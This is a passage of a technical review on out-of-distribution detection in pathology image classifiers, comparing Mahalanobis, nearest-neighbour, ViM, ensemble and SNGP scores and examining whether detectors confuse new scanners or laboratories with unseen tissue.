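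They also explain why softmax can be confident about a patch that lies far from all the training data. If every class is a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance, the class probabilities take exactly the softmax form and depend only on how the patch's distances to the class means compare. Suppose a patch lies 10 standard deviations from the mean for lung adenocarcinoma and 12 from the mean for squamous carcinoma. If the two cancers are equally common, the probability of adenocarcinoma is above 99.99%, although the patch resembles neither. Its Mahalanobis score is 10, which is very large.

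Lee and colleagues tested a network trained on ten classes of small photographs, using pictures of house numbers as the unfamiliar images. The plain Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 93.9%, compared with 89.9% for the maximum softmax probability. Adding a small perturbation to each image and combining scores from several layers of the network raised the Mahalanobis AUROC to 99.1%.

### Nearest neighbours and ViM

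A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from a new vector to the k-th closest training vector, and it makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. *Self-supervised large-scale kidney abnormality detection in drug safety assessment studies* (2025) describes the simplest version, with k = 1. A pathology foundation model turns each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers, the software combines the patch vectors into one vector per slide, and the distance to the closest normal slide is the abnormality score. A larger k makes the score less dependent on a single odd training example. Oh and colleagues set k to about 2.5 times the number of classes, or 15 for a six-class model.

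ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, also uses the classifier's logits, the numbers (one per label) that softmax turns into probabilities. In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) start from the observation that familiar feature vectors vary mostly along a limited set of directions. ViM splits a new vector into the part along those directions and the remainder, called the residual. A long residual means the patch differs from the average in ways that training patches rarely did.

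Wang and colleagues then turn the length of the residual, r, into the logit of an imaginary extra label, "unfamiliar". They multiply r by a constant α, chosen so that the extra logit is on average as large as the highest real logit across the training data. The score is the softmax probability of the extra label:

ViM = exp(αr) / (exp(αr) + Σ exp(logit of each real label))

If a lung cancer model gives a patch logits of 4 and 1, ordinary softmax gives the first label a probability of 0.95. Suppose the highest logit averages 4 in training and the residual averages 2, so α is 2. If the patch has a residual of 2, its extra logit is 4 and its ViM score is 0.49. An unseen tumour could produce the same two logits but have a residual of 4. Its extra logit would then be 8 and its ViM score 0.98, while softmax would still give the first label 0.95.

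### One axis for the laboratory and one for the tissue

All three scores measure distance, and a new laboratory can move a feature vector as far as a new tumour can. In a simplified example, each feature vector has two numbers, one that changes with the laboratory and one that changes with the tissue. The model is trained on a single class, with its mean at zero on both axes. If all the training slides come from one laboratory, the standard deviation might be 1 on both axes. Training on slides from many laboratories might widen it to 3 on the laboratory axis and leave it at 1 on the tissue axis.

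| New patch | Shift (laboratory, tissue) | Mahalanobis score, one training laboratory | Mahalanobis score, many training laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known tissue, new laboratory | (3, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| Unseen tissue, known laboratory | (0, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| Unseen tissue, new laboratory | (3, 3) | 4.2 | 3.2 |

The new laboratory and the unseen tissue get the same score when the training data come from one laboratory, but with many training laboratories, an alarm threshold of 2 classifies all three rows correctly. Training on more laboratories can also help the other two scores. A nearest-neighbour score for the new laboratory falls when the training data include slides from a similar one. In ViM, if the training data vary enough along a laboratory axis, that axis becomes one of the main directions, so a shift along it adds nothing to the residual.

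This only works if each class comes from several laboratories, because the covariance matrix measures variation around the class means. If one laboratory supplied all the adenocarcinomas and another all the squamous carcinomas, the difference between the laboratories would push the two class means apart without increasing the variance measured along that direction.

Training on more laboratories doesn't help a detector tell unseen tissue from stain variation when both change the same feature. Suppose one axis measures how dark the nuclei look. A stronger haematoxylin stain moves a familiar patch 3 units along it, and an unseen tumour with dark nuclei also moves 3 units. A detector trained on one laboratory gives both patches a score of 3. Training on many laboratories lowers both scores to 1, which removes the false alarm but also the detection. No threshold on that axis can separate the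 two patches. The problem is milder if the tumour's 3-unit shift lies midway between the laboratory and tissue axes, because the tumour still scores 2.2 after training on many laboratories.

Real feature vectors have hundreds of directions, and the training data vary very little along many of them. In *MaRS*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) tested several scores on the small images of dividing cells and look-alikes from Gutbrod and colleagues' benchmark. A hospital would want a score to detect new tumour types better than new scanners, but the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 92.6% for familiar tissue from new scanners and only 83.8% for other tumour types, some of which also came from different species and scanners.

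Their own method, MaRS, compresses each feature vector with a small network, reconstructs it and applies the Mahalanobis formula to the reconstruction error. It gives extra weight to directions in which errors on familiar images vary little, because unfamiliar cell images stood out most there. MaRS scored 93.4% on new scanners and 83.4% on other tumours. It needs no class labels, but it has the same bias towards detecting scanner changes, because any change along a low-variance direction has a large effect on the score.

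### Withheld breast lesions and colorectal tissue

Oh and colleagues tested held-out classes on two public collections of H&E patches. BreakHis contains eight types of breast lesion, four benign and four malignant. The team withheld one benign and one malignant type at a time, such as adenosis and ductal carcinoma, until it had withheld every type once. NCT-CRC contains nine types of colorectal patch, including fat, muscle, tumour and empty background, and the team withheld three at a time. Every network therefore learned six labels. The withheld patches came from the same collections as the familiar ones, unlike the squamous tumours in Thagaard and colleagues' test, so differences between hospitals are less likely to explain the results.

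The team compared nine scores from single networks with the entropy and mutual information of a four-network ensemble. Five of the single-network scores use only the classifier's outputs, the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores use only feature vectors, and ViM and one other score use both. The team repeated the comparison with 14 combinations of network design and pretraining (on everyday photographs, on pathology images or none). For each combination and each division of the classes, they averaged the results of ten training runs.

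The same study also tested whether the scores could predict mistakes on familiar tissue. The team added simulated blur, colour changes, scanning faults and artefacts to the test patches, then checked whether wrong predictions had higher uncertainty than correct ones. They measured this with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 100% if the uncertainty score is higher for every mistake than for any correct prediction, and 0% if the ranking is no better than random.

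These results are for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network the team had pretrained on labelled patches from 32 cancer types. All figures are percentages.

| Score | Withheld breast lesions, AUROC | Withheld colorectal tissue, AUROC | Mistakes on altered breast patches, rejection ratio | Mistakes on altered colorectal patches, rejection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 78.4 | 86.2 | 45.8 | 63.5 |
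| Mahalanobis | 83.6 | 92.8 | 26.8 | 37.9 |
| Nearest neighbour | 74.6 | 92.7 | 31.6 | 51.0 |
| ViM | 85.1 | 92.8 | 29.9 | 40.9 |
| Ensemble, entropy | 82.8 | 89.4 | 47.8 | 62.2 |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 82.8 | 85.9 | 37.1 | 52.1 |

ViM was the best of these scores at detecting withheld breast lesions and tied with the Mahalanobis score on colorectal tissue. Softmax and the ensemble's entropy were far better at detecting mistakes on altered images.

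The nearest-neighbour score performed excellently on colorectal tissue but was the worst in the table on breast lesions. Across all 14 combinations, it outperformed the ensemble's entropy nine times on colorectal tissue and four times on breast lesions. This may be because breast lesions look more alike than fat, muscle and mucus do, so a withheld lesion is more likely to have close neighbours among the known ones.

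Mutual information beat entropy in eight of the 14 breast comparisons but only one of the 14 colorectal ones, although in theory it is the better ensemble score for unseen tissue. Oh and colleagues still expect entropy to cause problems where many images are ambiguous.

### Distance from the data, distance from the boundary

Different methods win in the two halves of the table because unseen tissue and mistakes on familiar tissue affect the network differently. Wang and colleagues point out that a feature vector can change greatly in directions that the classifier's last layer maps to zero, which leaves the logits unchanged. An unseen tumour may differ from the training data mainly in those directions, and feature scores can detect that difference when output scores can't.

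Mistakes on familiar tissue occur when a patch crosses the boundary between two labels, and a patch can do this while staying close to a class mean. Suppose two classes have means 4 units apart and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A colour change moves one patch 5 units from its class mean in a direction that the last layer ignores. The classifier still gives the correct label with a probability above 99.9%, but the Mahalanobis score, which is the distance to the nearest class mean, is 5. Blur moves another patch 2.2 units from its own class mean towards the other one. The classifier gives this patch the wrong label with a probability of only 69%, but its Mahalanobis score is just 1.8. A warning based on distance would therefore flag the correct prediction instead of the mistake, which a warning based on softmax would catch.

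Oh and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the detailed features matter for unseen tissue, while predicting errors works better close to the final output. But the pattern has exceptions. With a network pretrained using MoCo v2, a self-supervised method, the Mahalanobis score had a rejection ratio of 33.3% on altered breast patches, compared with 21.1% for softmax.

The choice of network could also make feature scores useless. A ResNet-50 pretrained on everyday photographs classified only 43.8% of familiar breast patches correctly. Its Mahalanobis and ViM scores detected withheld lesions with AUROCs of 48.9% and 48.6%, no better than guessing, while the ensemble's entropy still reached 67.2%. The Mahalanobis score could do poorly even when the network was accurate. A network initialised from BiomedCLIP, a model pretrained on biomedical images and captions, classified 96.5% of familiar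 colorectal patches correctly, but its Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of only 74.2% on withheld tissue, compared with 84.0% for softmax and 87.9% for the ensemble.

ViM's lead also depends on the classifier attached to the features. In a test on dividing cells, Di Salvo and colleagues kept a general-purpose network fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top. ViM scored 45.8% for new scanners and 47.0% for related tumours, while a score based only on residuals scored 92.1% and 82.9%. The classifier's logits probably outweighed the useful part of ViM.

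Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbour and ViM scores require access to the feature vectors, which a hospital may not have with a commercial product. They also require statistics computed from the training data, and the nearest-neighbour method must store a vector for each example. An ensemble avoids these requirements but involves training and running several networks. The ensemble was more accurate than a single network in every setting Oh and colleagues tried.

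### What the reviewers questioned

In a published review of the conference paper by Oh and colleagues, one peer reviewer argued that withholding classes tests generalisation more than true out-of-distribution detection. The team replied that the withheld and known classes share no labels, and that a model trained on cats and dogs can't generalise to birds. The reply is convincing, because a network with no output for ductal carcinoma can't classify it correctly, however robust its features are. The same reviewer found the problem statement unclear and wanted to see how pathologists would use a model that can output "I don't know". The team considered that outside the study's scope, and the reviewer changed their recommendation from rejection to weak acceptance.

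Another reviewer, who recommended acceptance, noted that the team had repeated every experiment but didn't report how much the results varied. This is a more serious problem for anyone choosing between scores, because ViM leads the ensemble in the ConvNeXt results by only 2.4 points on breast lesions and 3.4 on colorectal tissue. Without the variation, it is hard to know whether such gaps would persist if the models were trained again. ViM won in 23 of 28 settings, which makes pure luck unlikely, but this is weaker evidence than 28 separate studies because the settings reuse the same two collections.

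The breast results may also overstate how well distance scores work. Oh and colleagues put a fifth of the familiar BreakHis samples into the test set and don't mention keeping each patient's images together. If the same patient appears in both training and testing, familiar test patches will have unusually close neighbours in the training data, while the withheld lesions will not.

The study also did not directly compare scores for withheld tissue with scores for altered patches that the classifier had classified correctly. The rejection ratios suggest that the two would be hard to tell apart, since many correctly classified patches have high distance scores and could score the same as unseen tissue.

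### Networks trained to preserve distance

All the scores above are calculated from a finished network. Researchers can also change the network so that its uncertainty depends on distance from the training data. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) shows why ordinary ensembles lack this property. In experiments with two-dimensional points, the uncertainty of ensembles and dropout depended on distance from the boundary between classes, so it could be low for points far from any training data.

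The proposed alternative, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), changes the network in two ways. It limits the hidden layers so that they don't map very different inputs close together, and it uses a new final layer that gives greater uncertainty as inputs move away from the training data. SNGP needs only one network and one run per image.

In *Uncertainty estimation for out-of-distribution detection in computational histopathology*, a distance-aware method beat dropout and ensembles, but every method became less accurate and less well calibrated on novel samples, meaning that its stated confidence matched its accuracy less closely. The study also found limits to rejecting such samples with an uncertainty threshold. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) reports that SNGP increased the share of patients correctly classified as having one of two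 lung cancers from 84.3% to 87.5%. This is a useful gain, but the model had been trained on both cancers.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes*, Meleti and Nirschl (2026) trained SNGP on images of white blood cells and tested it on images of brain, colon and heart tissue. SNGP separated the tissue from the blood cells with AUROCs of 97% to 100%, compared with 39% to 83% for an ordinary network. The study didn't include ensembles, and the test is easy because blood cells and colon tissue look so different.

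Two other results from the study are more informative because they show how SNGP responded to familiar material from a new source. It scored white blood cells from another laboratory and microscope as almost entirely unfamiliar, with an AUROC of 98.1%. When trained instead on amyloid plaques, which are protein deposits in the brain, it had an AUROC of 44.8% for plaques from a second dataset. This is close to ideal for a detector of unseen tissue, because those plaques have the same labels and shouldn't trigger an alarm, though Meleti and Nirschl describe the result as worse than random. By the study's measure of image difference, the two blood cell datasets were more than five times as far apart as the two plaque datasets. SNGP therefore flagged the large change of source but not the small one, although neither changed the task.

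### A separate threshold for every lesion in mouse liver

Drug companies examine animal tissue for signs of toxicity, and most of the tissue is healthy. In *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained a network to label each pixel of mouse liver slides as healthy tissue, one of eight kinds of lesion, or an area without tissue. Their 742 H&E slides came from 44 studies, some of which they kept for testing. They withheld apoptosis (the death of single cells) and staining and processing artefacts from training, and treated them together as unknown findings.

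The usual approach sets one Mahalanobis threshold for all classes, but the distances of familiar tissue differed widely between healthy liver and the various lesions. The shared covariance matrix may contribute, since every training pixel counts equally and the most abundant classes therefore influence it most. Lesions whose features vary differently from those of the abundant classes would then look distant even when the network has learned them.

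Graf and colleagues instead scale every feature vector to the same length, then measure its distance to the class that the network predicts. They compare this distance with that class's own threshold, set so that 99.6% of the training and validation pixels assigned to the class fall within it. The figures below are percentages of tissue, averaged over five trained models.

| Error | One threshold | Class-specific thresholds |
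|---|---|---|
| Diseased tissue called healthy | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Healthy tissue called diseased | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Known lesion called unknown | 33.86 | 3.64 |
| Unknown finding called a known lesion | 0.32 | 10.51 |
| Unknown finding called healthy | 0.14 | 0.11 |

With class-specific thresholds, the system misses almost the same amount of disease but labels far fewer known lesions "unknown". The drawback is that it gives about a tenth of the unknown findings the name of a known lesion. Graf and colleagues accept this trade-off because known lesions are more common and a pathologist would look at the area either way. In their headline miss rate of 0.16%, they count any alarm as a success, even one with the wrong name, and include artefacts among the diseased tissue.

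With class-specific thresholds, the system called 6.90% of the unknown findings healthy when it used an output score, the maximum softmax probability. That is over 60 times the rate with Mahalanobis distance. The team left out ensembles and nearest-neighbour scores because they would need too much graphics memory for such large images, so the study can't show whether an ensemble would have done as well as Mahalanobis distance.

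The error rates are probably somewhat optimistic. The team chose the share of pixels to accept that gave the best balance of errors on the test set, which a laboratory couldn't do with new slides. The unknown findings in the test set covered only 78 marked regions, compared with an average of 1,101 for each known class. All the slides also came from one model of scanner, so the results don't show how a new scanner would affect the thresholds.

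Even on one scanner, some healthy tissue was far from the rest in feature space. Liver cells store sugar as glycogen, and most of the healthy training tissue contained plenty of it. Healthy areas with little glycogen looked denser and pinker, and they appeared among the outliers along with compressed cells at the tissue edge. In a toxicity study, the system marked part of a healthy liver from the low-dose group as unknown for this reason. Graf and colleagues say this is not an error, because the tissue did differ from most of the training data. For a pathologist looking for disease, it is still a false alarm, because the tissue was healthy.

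Adding more low-glycogen livers to the training data would widen the range that the detector accepts, as adding laboratories does in the two-axis example, but it could also make the detector miss disease. The network sometimes mislabelled healthy low-glycogen areas as necrosis (dead tissue) because their cytoplasm was denser and darker than usual. This suggests that low glycogen and necrosis move the feature vectors in partly the same direction, so a detector that tolerates more low glycogen may also miss more necrosis.

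## Do detectors mistake a new laboratory or scanner for new tissue?

Some detectors do, and others barely react to either change. In a benchmark by Gutbrod and colleagues, the best detector was trained on breast cancer slides from one scanner. At a threshold that flagged 4% of new images from that scanner, it flagged 95% of breast cancer images from another scanner in the same hospital. It could have caught at most 77% of images of either of two tumour types absent from its training data. In a study of liver biopsies, a detector failed in a different way, giving no warning when an unfamiliar stain ruined a model's output.

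### What a small shift in scores does to the alarm

A change of scanner can make a detector raise many more false alarms. Suppose a detector's scores for known tissue follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of these slides. If a new scanner raises every score by 1, the same threshold flags every slide that would have scored above 0.645 on the old scanner, which is 26% of known tissue. The false alarm rate is about five times as high, although the patients and their diseases are the same.

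Suppose also that, on each scanner, an unseen tumour scores 2 points higher than known tissue. The table gives the share of slides flagged at the original threshold and at a threshold reset for the new scanner.

| Slides | Threshold 1.645 | Threshold 2.645 |
|---|---|---|
| Known tissue, old scanner | 5% | 0.4% |
| Known tissue, new scanner | 26% | 5% |
| Unseen tumour, old scanner | 64% | 26% |
| Unseen tumour, new scanner | 91% | 64% |

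Resetting the threshold brings false alarms on the new scanner back to 5%, but it lowers detection of the tumour there from 91% to 64%, the same rate as on the old scanner with its original threshold. If the hospital still uses the old scanner and applies the new threshold to both, it will detect only 26% of the tumours scanned on the old one. Separate thresholds avoid this loss, provided the software can identify which scanner was used for each slide and the hospital has enough known tissue from each scanner to set the thresholds.

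A scanner that lowers every score by 1 is more dangerous. At the original threshold, false alarms fall to 0.4% and detection of the tumour falls to 26%. Staff would see fewer alarms and might think the detector had improved.

The AUROC on each scanner stays at 92% because the gap between known tissue and the tumour doesn't change. But tumours from the old scanner score higher than known tissue from the new one in only 76% of pairs. Kahya and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that pathology detectors generalise poorly to slides from other centres, and shifts like these may help explain why.

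### Lymph nodes from Toulouse and Dijon

Syrykh, Abreu and colleagues (2020) tested both kinds of change in *Accurate diagnosis of lymphoma on whole-slide histopathology images using deep learning*. They trained networks to distinguish follicular lymphoma from follicular hyperplasia, a benign lymph node reaction that can look very similar. Their 378 slides included 197 lymphomas from Toulouse and Dijon and 181 cases of hyperplasia, all from Toulouse.

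Their uncertainty score was dropout variance, the variation in predictions between runs of Monte Carlo dropout. When the training slides came from both cities, the networks diagnosed slides with an AUROC of 92% to 99%, depending on the magnification, and the variance predicted their mistakes well. At one magnification, setting aside the most uncertain 23% of slides left no errors, as long as each diagnosis had its own threshold. With a single threshold, the team had to set aside 36%.

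These results may overstate the networks' performance, since every slide from Dijon showed lymphoma. A network could have diagnosed those slides from Dijon's staining rather than from signs of the disease.

The team then trained networks on Toulouse slides only. The networks performed perfectly on other Toulouse slides in the validation set, but their diagnostic AUROC fell to between 63% and 69% on a test set of 24 slides from each city. A variance threshold of 0.03 rejected at most 10% of predictions on Toulouse slides and more than half of those on Dijon slides.

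The true rejection rate for the Dijon slides may be higher. The chart of variances compares the Toulouse validation slides with the whole test set, half of which also came from Toulouse. If "more than half" refers to the whole test set, and the threshold rejected 10% of the Toulouse slides in it, it must have rejected about 90% of the Dijon slides.

Many of these alarms were justified, because the networks were unreliable on Dijon slides. But Syrykh and colleagues found that accuracy was as low on the half of the slides with the most certain predictions as on the whole test set. The laboratory could therefore use variance to detect that something had changed, but not to identify which diagnoses were safe to use.

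For unseen tissue, the team used 65 slides of other small B-cell lymphomas, including mantle cell and marginal zone lymphoma, all diagnosed in Toulouse. The networks could only classify each slide as follicular lymphoma or hyperplasia, and their variance was higher than on familiar slides. The team plotted this result as a pair of curves but reported no AUROC or rejection rate. They concluded that dropout variance can reject slides outside the model's scope, which goes further than the evidence, because a higher average variance doesn't show how many mantle cell lymphomas a threshold of 0.03 would catch.

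Variance also could not tell the two kinds of change apart, because it is a single number that rose for both. A slide above the threshold could be an ordinary follicular lymphoma from Dijon or a mantle cell lymphoma from Toulouse. The two tests also seem to have used differently trained networks, so their variances aren't directly comparable. Syrykh and colleagues suggest using variance before deployment to collect slides for another round of training. This is more realistic, because a pathologist would look at the slides and see why they were unusual.

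### Breast cancer on three scanners

Gutbrod and colleagues' benchmark separates the two changes better because its source images are varied. *A comprehensive multi-domain dataset for mitotic figure detection* (Aubreville, Wilm and colleagues, 2023) describes these images, which show 503 human and dog tumours of seven types and were made with five scanners. The dataset extends the training sets of two competitions called MIDOG, and the benchmark uses the same name.

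The benchmark's classifier, which looks for dividing cells in small crops, learned from 40 breast cancers from Utrecht, all scanned on one Hamamatsu model. The familiar test crops came from five more patients in the same set. The unfamiliar crops fall into three groups:

- Breast cancers from Utrecht, scanned on a different Hamamatsu model or on a Leica scanner.
- Neuroendocrine tumours and melanomas from Utrecht, scanned on the original model.
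- Dog tumours from Vienna, Berlin and New York, scanned on other models.

The table below shows AUROCs (%) for distinguishing each group's image sets from the familiar crops, averaged over the sets in the group. A detector that responded only to new tumours would score about 50% in the first column and close to 100% in the other two. "Residual" is the part of the ViM score that uses only feature vectors.

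| Score | Breast cancer, new scanner | New human tumours, original scanner | Dog tumours, new laboratory and scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 99.2 | 72.6 | 99.5 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 58.6 | 58.1 | 65.3 |
| Residual | 60.3 | 59.7 | 68.2 |
| ViM | 59.7 | 56.3 | 65.2 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.0 | 56.9 | 63.5 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 53.4 | 56.9 | 55.5 |

The multi-layer Mahalanobis score performs very well on the dog tumours and almost identically on breast cancer from new scanners, but much worse on new human tumours from the original scanner. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that its success depends heavily on detecting acquisition shift. The multi-layer score uses the network's early layers, which respond to edges and colours, while the one-layer version uses only the features just before the output.

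The way the score combines its layers encourages this mistake. It learns a weight for each layer from examples of familiar and unfamiliar images. In this benchmark, the unfamiliar examples came from all seven sets of new tumours, five of which also differed in laboratory and scanner. A layer that detects the scanner is therefore very useful for separating the two groups. In *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) found that the learned weights favoured shallow layers on MIDOG but deeper ones on everyday photographs.

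The benchmark's FPR95 values show how this bias affects an alarm. They must be the share of familiar crops flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones, because they are all multiples of 1/251 and the test set has 251 familiar crops. The benchmark's written definition instead describes the share of unfamiliar crops let through. For breast cancer on the other Hamamatsu scanner, the value is 3.6%, or nine familiar crops.

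The AUROC limits the share of neuroendocrine tumour crops that the same threshold could catch. Any crop above the threshold scores higher than the 96.4% of familiar crops below it, so if the threshold caught a share *t* of the tumour crops, the AUROC would be at least 0.964 × *t*. The AUROC is 71.5%, so *t* can't exceed 74%. For melanoma, with an AUROC of 73.8%, the limit is 77%. The actual shares could be much lower. If the scores of familiar and neuroendocrine crops were normally distributed with equal spread, the threshold would catch only about 16% of the neuroendocrine crops.

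The other scores are much less sensitive to the scanner, but they also barely detect the tumours. Softmax is the only score in the table that does better on new human tumours than on new scanners, and its 56.9% is close to guessing.

The task is also unusually hard because each crop is only 50 pixels wide, or about 12 micrometres, roughly the size of one cell. Pathologists often recognise a tumour by how its cells are arranged, which a crop this small doesn't show. The familiar test set has only five patients, so one unusual slide could shift every figure in the table. The results are a poor guide to how well a detector would find melanoma on a whole slide, but they show that a high score can come from the scanner.

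### Counting the new scanner as familiar

If the classifier still works on breast cancer images from the new scanners, those images should be grouped with the familiar ones, as in the "full-spectrum" test. Gutbrod and colleagues did not merge the two groups because they prefer to study detection and generalisation separately. Their published AUROCs still allow a rough estimate of the effect of merging.

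The estimate assumes that scores in every group are normally distributed with the same spread. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

AUROC (tumour against new scanner) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(tumour AUROC) − Φ⁻¹(scanner AUROC))

Both AUROCs on the right are measured against the original familiar crops. For the multi-layer Mahalanobis score, the AUROC is 72.6% for the new human tumours, which corresponds to 0.60, and 99.2% for the new scanners, which corresponds to 2.40. The difference is −1.80, and Φ(−1.80) is about 4%, so a new human tumour would score higher than breast cancer from a new scanner in only about four of every 100 pairs.

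If the familiar group contained equal numbers of crops from the original and new scanners, the detector with the best result in the benchmark would have an overall AUROC of about 38%, the average of 72.6% and 4%, which is worse than guessing. The same calculation gives about 55% for softmax and the residual score, 54% for the one-layer Mahalanobis score, 53% for nearest neighbours and 51% for ViM. Distance scores would have no clear advantage over the classifier's own output, and none of these detectors would be useful in a hospital.

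Distance scores would keep some advantage over softmax on the dog tumours, with about 78% for the multi-layer Mahalanobis score and 61% for the one-layer version, compared with 54% for softmax. But those tumours also came from other laboratories, so differences in staining may still explain some of the advantage.

Whether the two groups should be merged depends on how the classifier performs. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) acknowledges that no universal boundary separates harmless acquisition shifts from those that make a model unreliable. For MIDOG, the classifier's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false detections, was 81.9% on crops from the original scanner, but that doesn't show whether it worked on the other two. If it failed there, the multi-layer score's alarms would have been useful warnings, though they wouldn't have meant that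 the tissue was new.

### High averages without recognising tissue

Several newer detectors have much better reported results on the seven sets of new tumours in MIDOG. *ReMaD* (Bolluyt and Comaniciu, 2026) applies the Mahalanobis formula to feature vectors from general-purpose models trained on images and captions. Its AUROCs ranged from 81% to 89%, compared with 63% for the one-layer score in the original benchmark.

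They also dropped the directions in which the training images varied least, because the formula magnifies these directions and many of them may be irrelevant to cells with a general-purpose model. This raised the AUROC by only 0.3 to 1.0 points, so most of the improvement over the original benchmark must have come from something else, probably the feature vectors.

These averages are hard to interpret because a detector could reach them without distinguishing tissue types at all. If it recognised only the original laboratory and scanner, and did so perfectly, it would score 100% on the five sets of dog tumours and 50% on the two sets of human tumours from Utrecht. Its average would be 85.7%, in the middle of the range that Bolluyt and Comaniciu report.

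The same problem affects PRISM, the detector proposed by Krumpl and colleagues. It combines features from shallow and deep layers into one vector and, unlike the multi-layer Mahalanobis score, needs no unfamiliar examples to set its weights. Its AUROC on MIDOG is 92.0%, an average that gives equal weight to the new tumours and to two sets of more distant images. These more distant images have different stains, so the imaginary detector would score 100% on them and 92.9% overall, slightly better than PRISM.

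This doesn't mean that either method responds only to the scanner. Separate results for the two Utrecht tumours and for breast cancer on the new scanners would settle the question, but Bolluyt and Comaniciu leave out the new-scanner images and give only an average for the tumours. *CLASP* (2026), which uses vision-language models, also averages the seven sets. Di Salvo and colleagues tested new scanners with general-purpose features and found that the Mahalanobis score detected them better than it detected new tumours, which gives some reason for suspicion.

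### An unfamiliar stain that raised no alarm

The liver study used Sirius Red, a stain that varies far more than H&E. Sirius Red colours collagen, the protein that builds up in scarred livers, but some laboratories add green, blue or purple dyes to show the surrounding tissue. In *Enhancing liver fibrosis measurement*, Wojciechowska, Malacrino and colleagues (2026) analysed 686 biopsies from more than 20 hospitals and research sites, grouped into four cohorts. They trained ensembles of ten networks to mark collagen pixel by pixel, using annotated slides from three cohorts and keeping the fourth for testing.

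At each pixel, they measured the ensemble's disagreement as the variance of the ten predicted probabilities:

disagreement = (1/10) Σ (pₘ − p̄)²

Here pₘ is the probability of collagen from network m and p̄ is the average. The disagreement is 0 if all the networks agree and peaks at 0.25 if five predict 0 and five predict 1. A second term, (1/10) Σ pₘ(1 − pₘ), measures ambiguity in the image itself and is highest along the edges of collagen fibres. The total uncertainty is the sum of the disagreement and this second term.

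In the example images, uncertainty was high where the colours were unfamiliar or the collagen was faint. An air bubble also stood out in the map of disagreement. Wojciechowska and colleagues therefore suggest that values well above 0.002 could mark unreliable areas for a pathologist to check.

The averages for whole cohorts are less encouraging. The table gives results for the medium-sized network of the three tested, trained on all three training cohorts. Accuracy is the Dice score, which is twice the area that both the model and the annotator marked, divided by the sum of the areas each marked. A perfect match scores 1.

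| Cohort | Dice score | Disagreement | Total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM (training) | 0.834 | 0.002 | 0.028 |
| PREV (training) | 0.864 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| UK-AIH (training) | 0.795 | 0.001 | 0.045 |
| HepaT1ca (new) | 0.555 | 0.002 | 0.020 |

Accuracy dropped sharply on the new cohort, but average disagreement was no higher than on CALM, and average total uncertainty was lower than on two of the training cohorts. An alarm based on these averages would have missed the cohort on which the model performed worst. The scanner is unlikely to have caused the drop, because CALM and HepaT1ca used the same scanner model. The stain is a more likely cause, since the new slides appeared to contain olive and blue dyes along with the red.

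Averaging the disagreement may have hidden some useful warnings, just as averaging over patches can hide a small area of foreign tissue. A map would still show them.

The choice of images may also have affected the comparison. The team discarded images with less than 5% collagen from the training cohorts but seems to have kept them in the new one. Images with little collagen have low uncertainty, and small errors reduce their Dice scores more. Only five annotated slides came from the new cohort. The team had annotations for every test image, so they could have checked whether the most uncertain images were also the least accurately segmented. Instead, they rely on examples to argue that the maps identify unreliable areas.

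### Which combinations are missing

The table places the three studies in the two-by-two comparison of tissue and laboratory, counting a new scanner as a new laboratory.

| Test | Known tissue, known laboratory | Known tissue, new laboratory | Unseen tissue, known laboratory | Unseen tissue, new laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymphoma | Toulouse slides | Dijon slides | Other lymphomas from Toulouse | Empty |
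| MIDOG | Breast cancer, original scanner | Breast cancer, two other scanners | Human tumours, original scanner | Dog tumours, other laboratories |
| Liver fibrosis | Three training cohorts | Fourth cohort | Empty | Empty |

The liver study didn't test a new disease, so it can't show whether ensemble disagreement would reveal one. The lymphoma study included no other lymphomas from Dijon, and its entries come from separate experiments.

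MIDOG has an entry in every cell of the table, but the entries aren't matched. All its breast cancers came from Utrecht, so it tests known tissue on a new scanner but not from a new laboratory. The unseen tumours in the last two columns differ in type and species. If a detector scores dog lung cancer higher than human melanoma, the cause could be the tumour, the species, the stain or the scanner.

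It comes closest to a controlled comparison with two sets of dog soft tissue sarcomas, one from New York and one from Vienna, digitized on the same model of scanner. The one-layer Mahalanobis score reached 62.6% on the New York tumours and 61.0% on the Vienna tumours, so changing the laboratory made little difference. But both laboratories were new to the detector, and the Vienna set had only 15 tumours.

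Rescanning the slides of the Utrecht melanomas and neuroendocrine tumours on the other two scanners would be a better test. Researchers could then examine each tumour with and without the change of scanner, and compare it with breast cancer scanned on the same machine.

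## Why do image features reveal the laboratory, and can that signal be removed?

Image features reveal the laboratory because networks learn whatever patterns recur in their training slides, and a hospital's way of preparing tissue affects every slide it sends. Developers can remove much of this signal, at least for hospitals whose slides they already have. Removing it often helps a classifier work in a new hospital, but the effect on detectors of unseen tissue is much less clear. Some corrections can also erase signs of disease along with the staining differences.

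### Hospital signatures in The Cancer Genome Atlas

The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) is a public collection of more than 20,000 digital slides from many hospitals. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, trained networks to recognise which hospital had submitted a slide. Across six cancer types, the average AUROC ranged from 96.4% for squamous lung cancer to 99.8% for clear cell kidney cancer. Hospitals also treat different patients, which could help identify them, so the team trained another network on clinical details such as age, ancestry and tumour stage. Its average AUROC was only 62.3%, which suggests that most of the signal comes from how hospitals prepare and scan the tissue.

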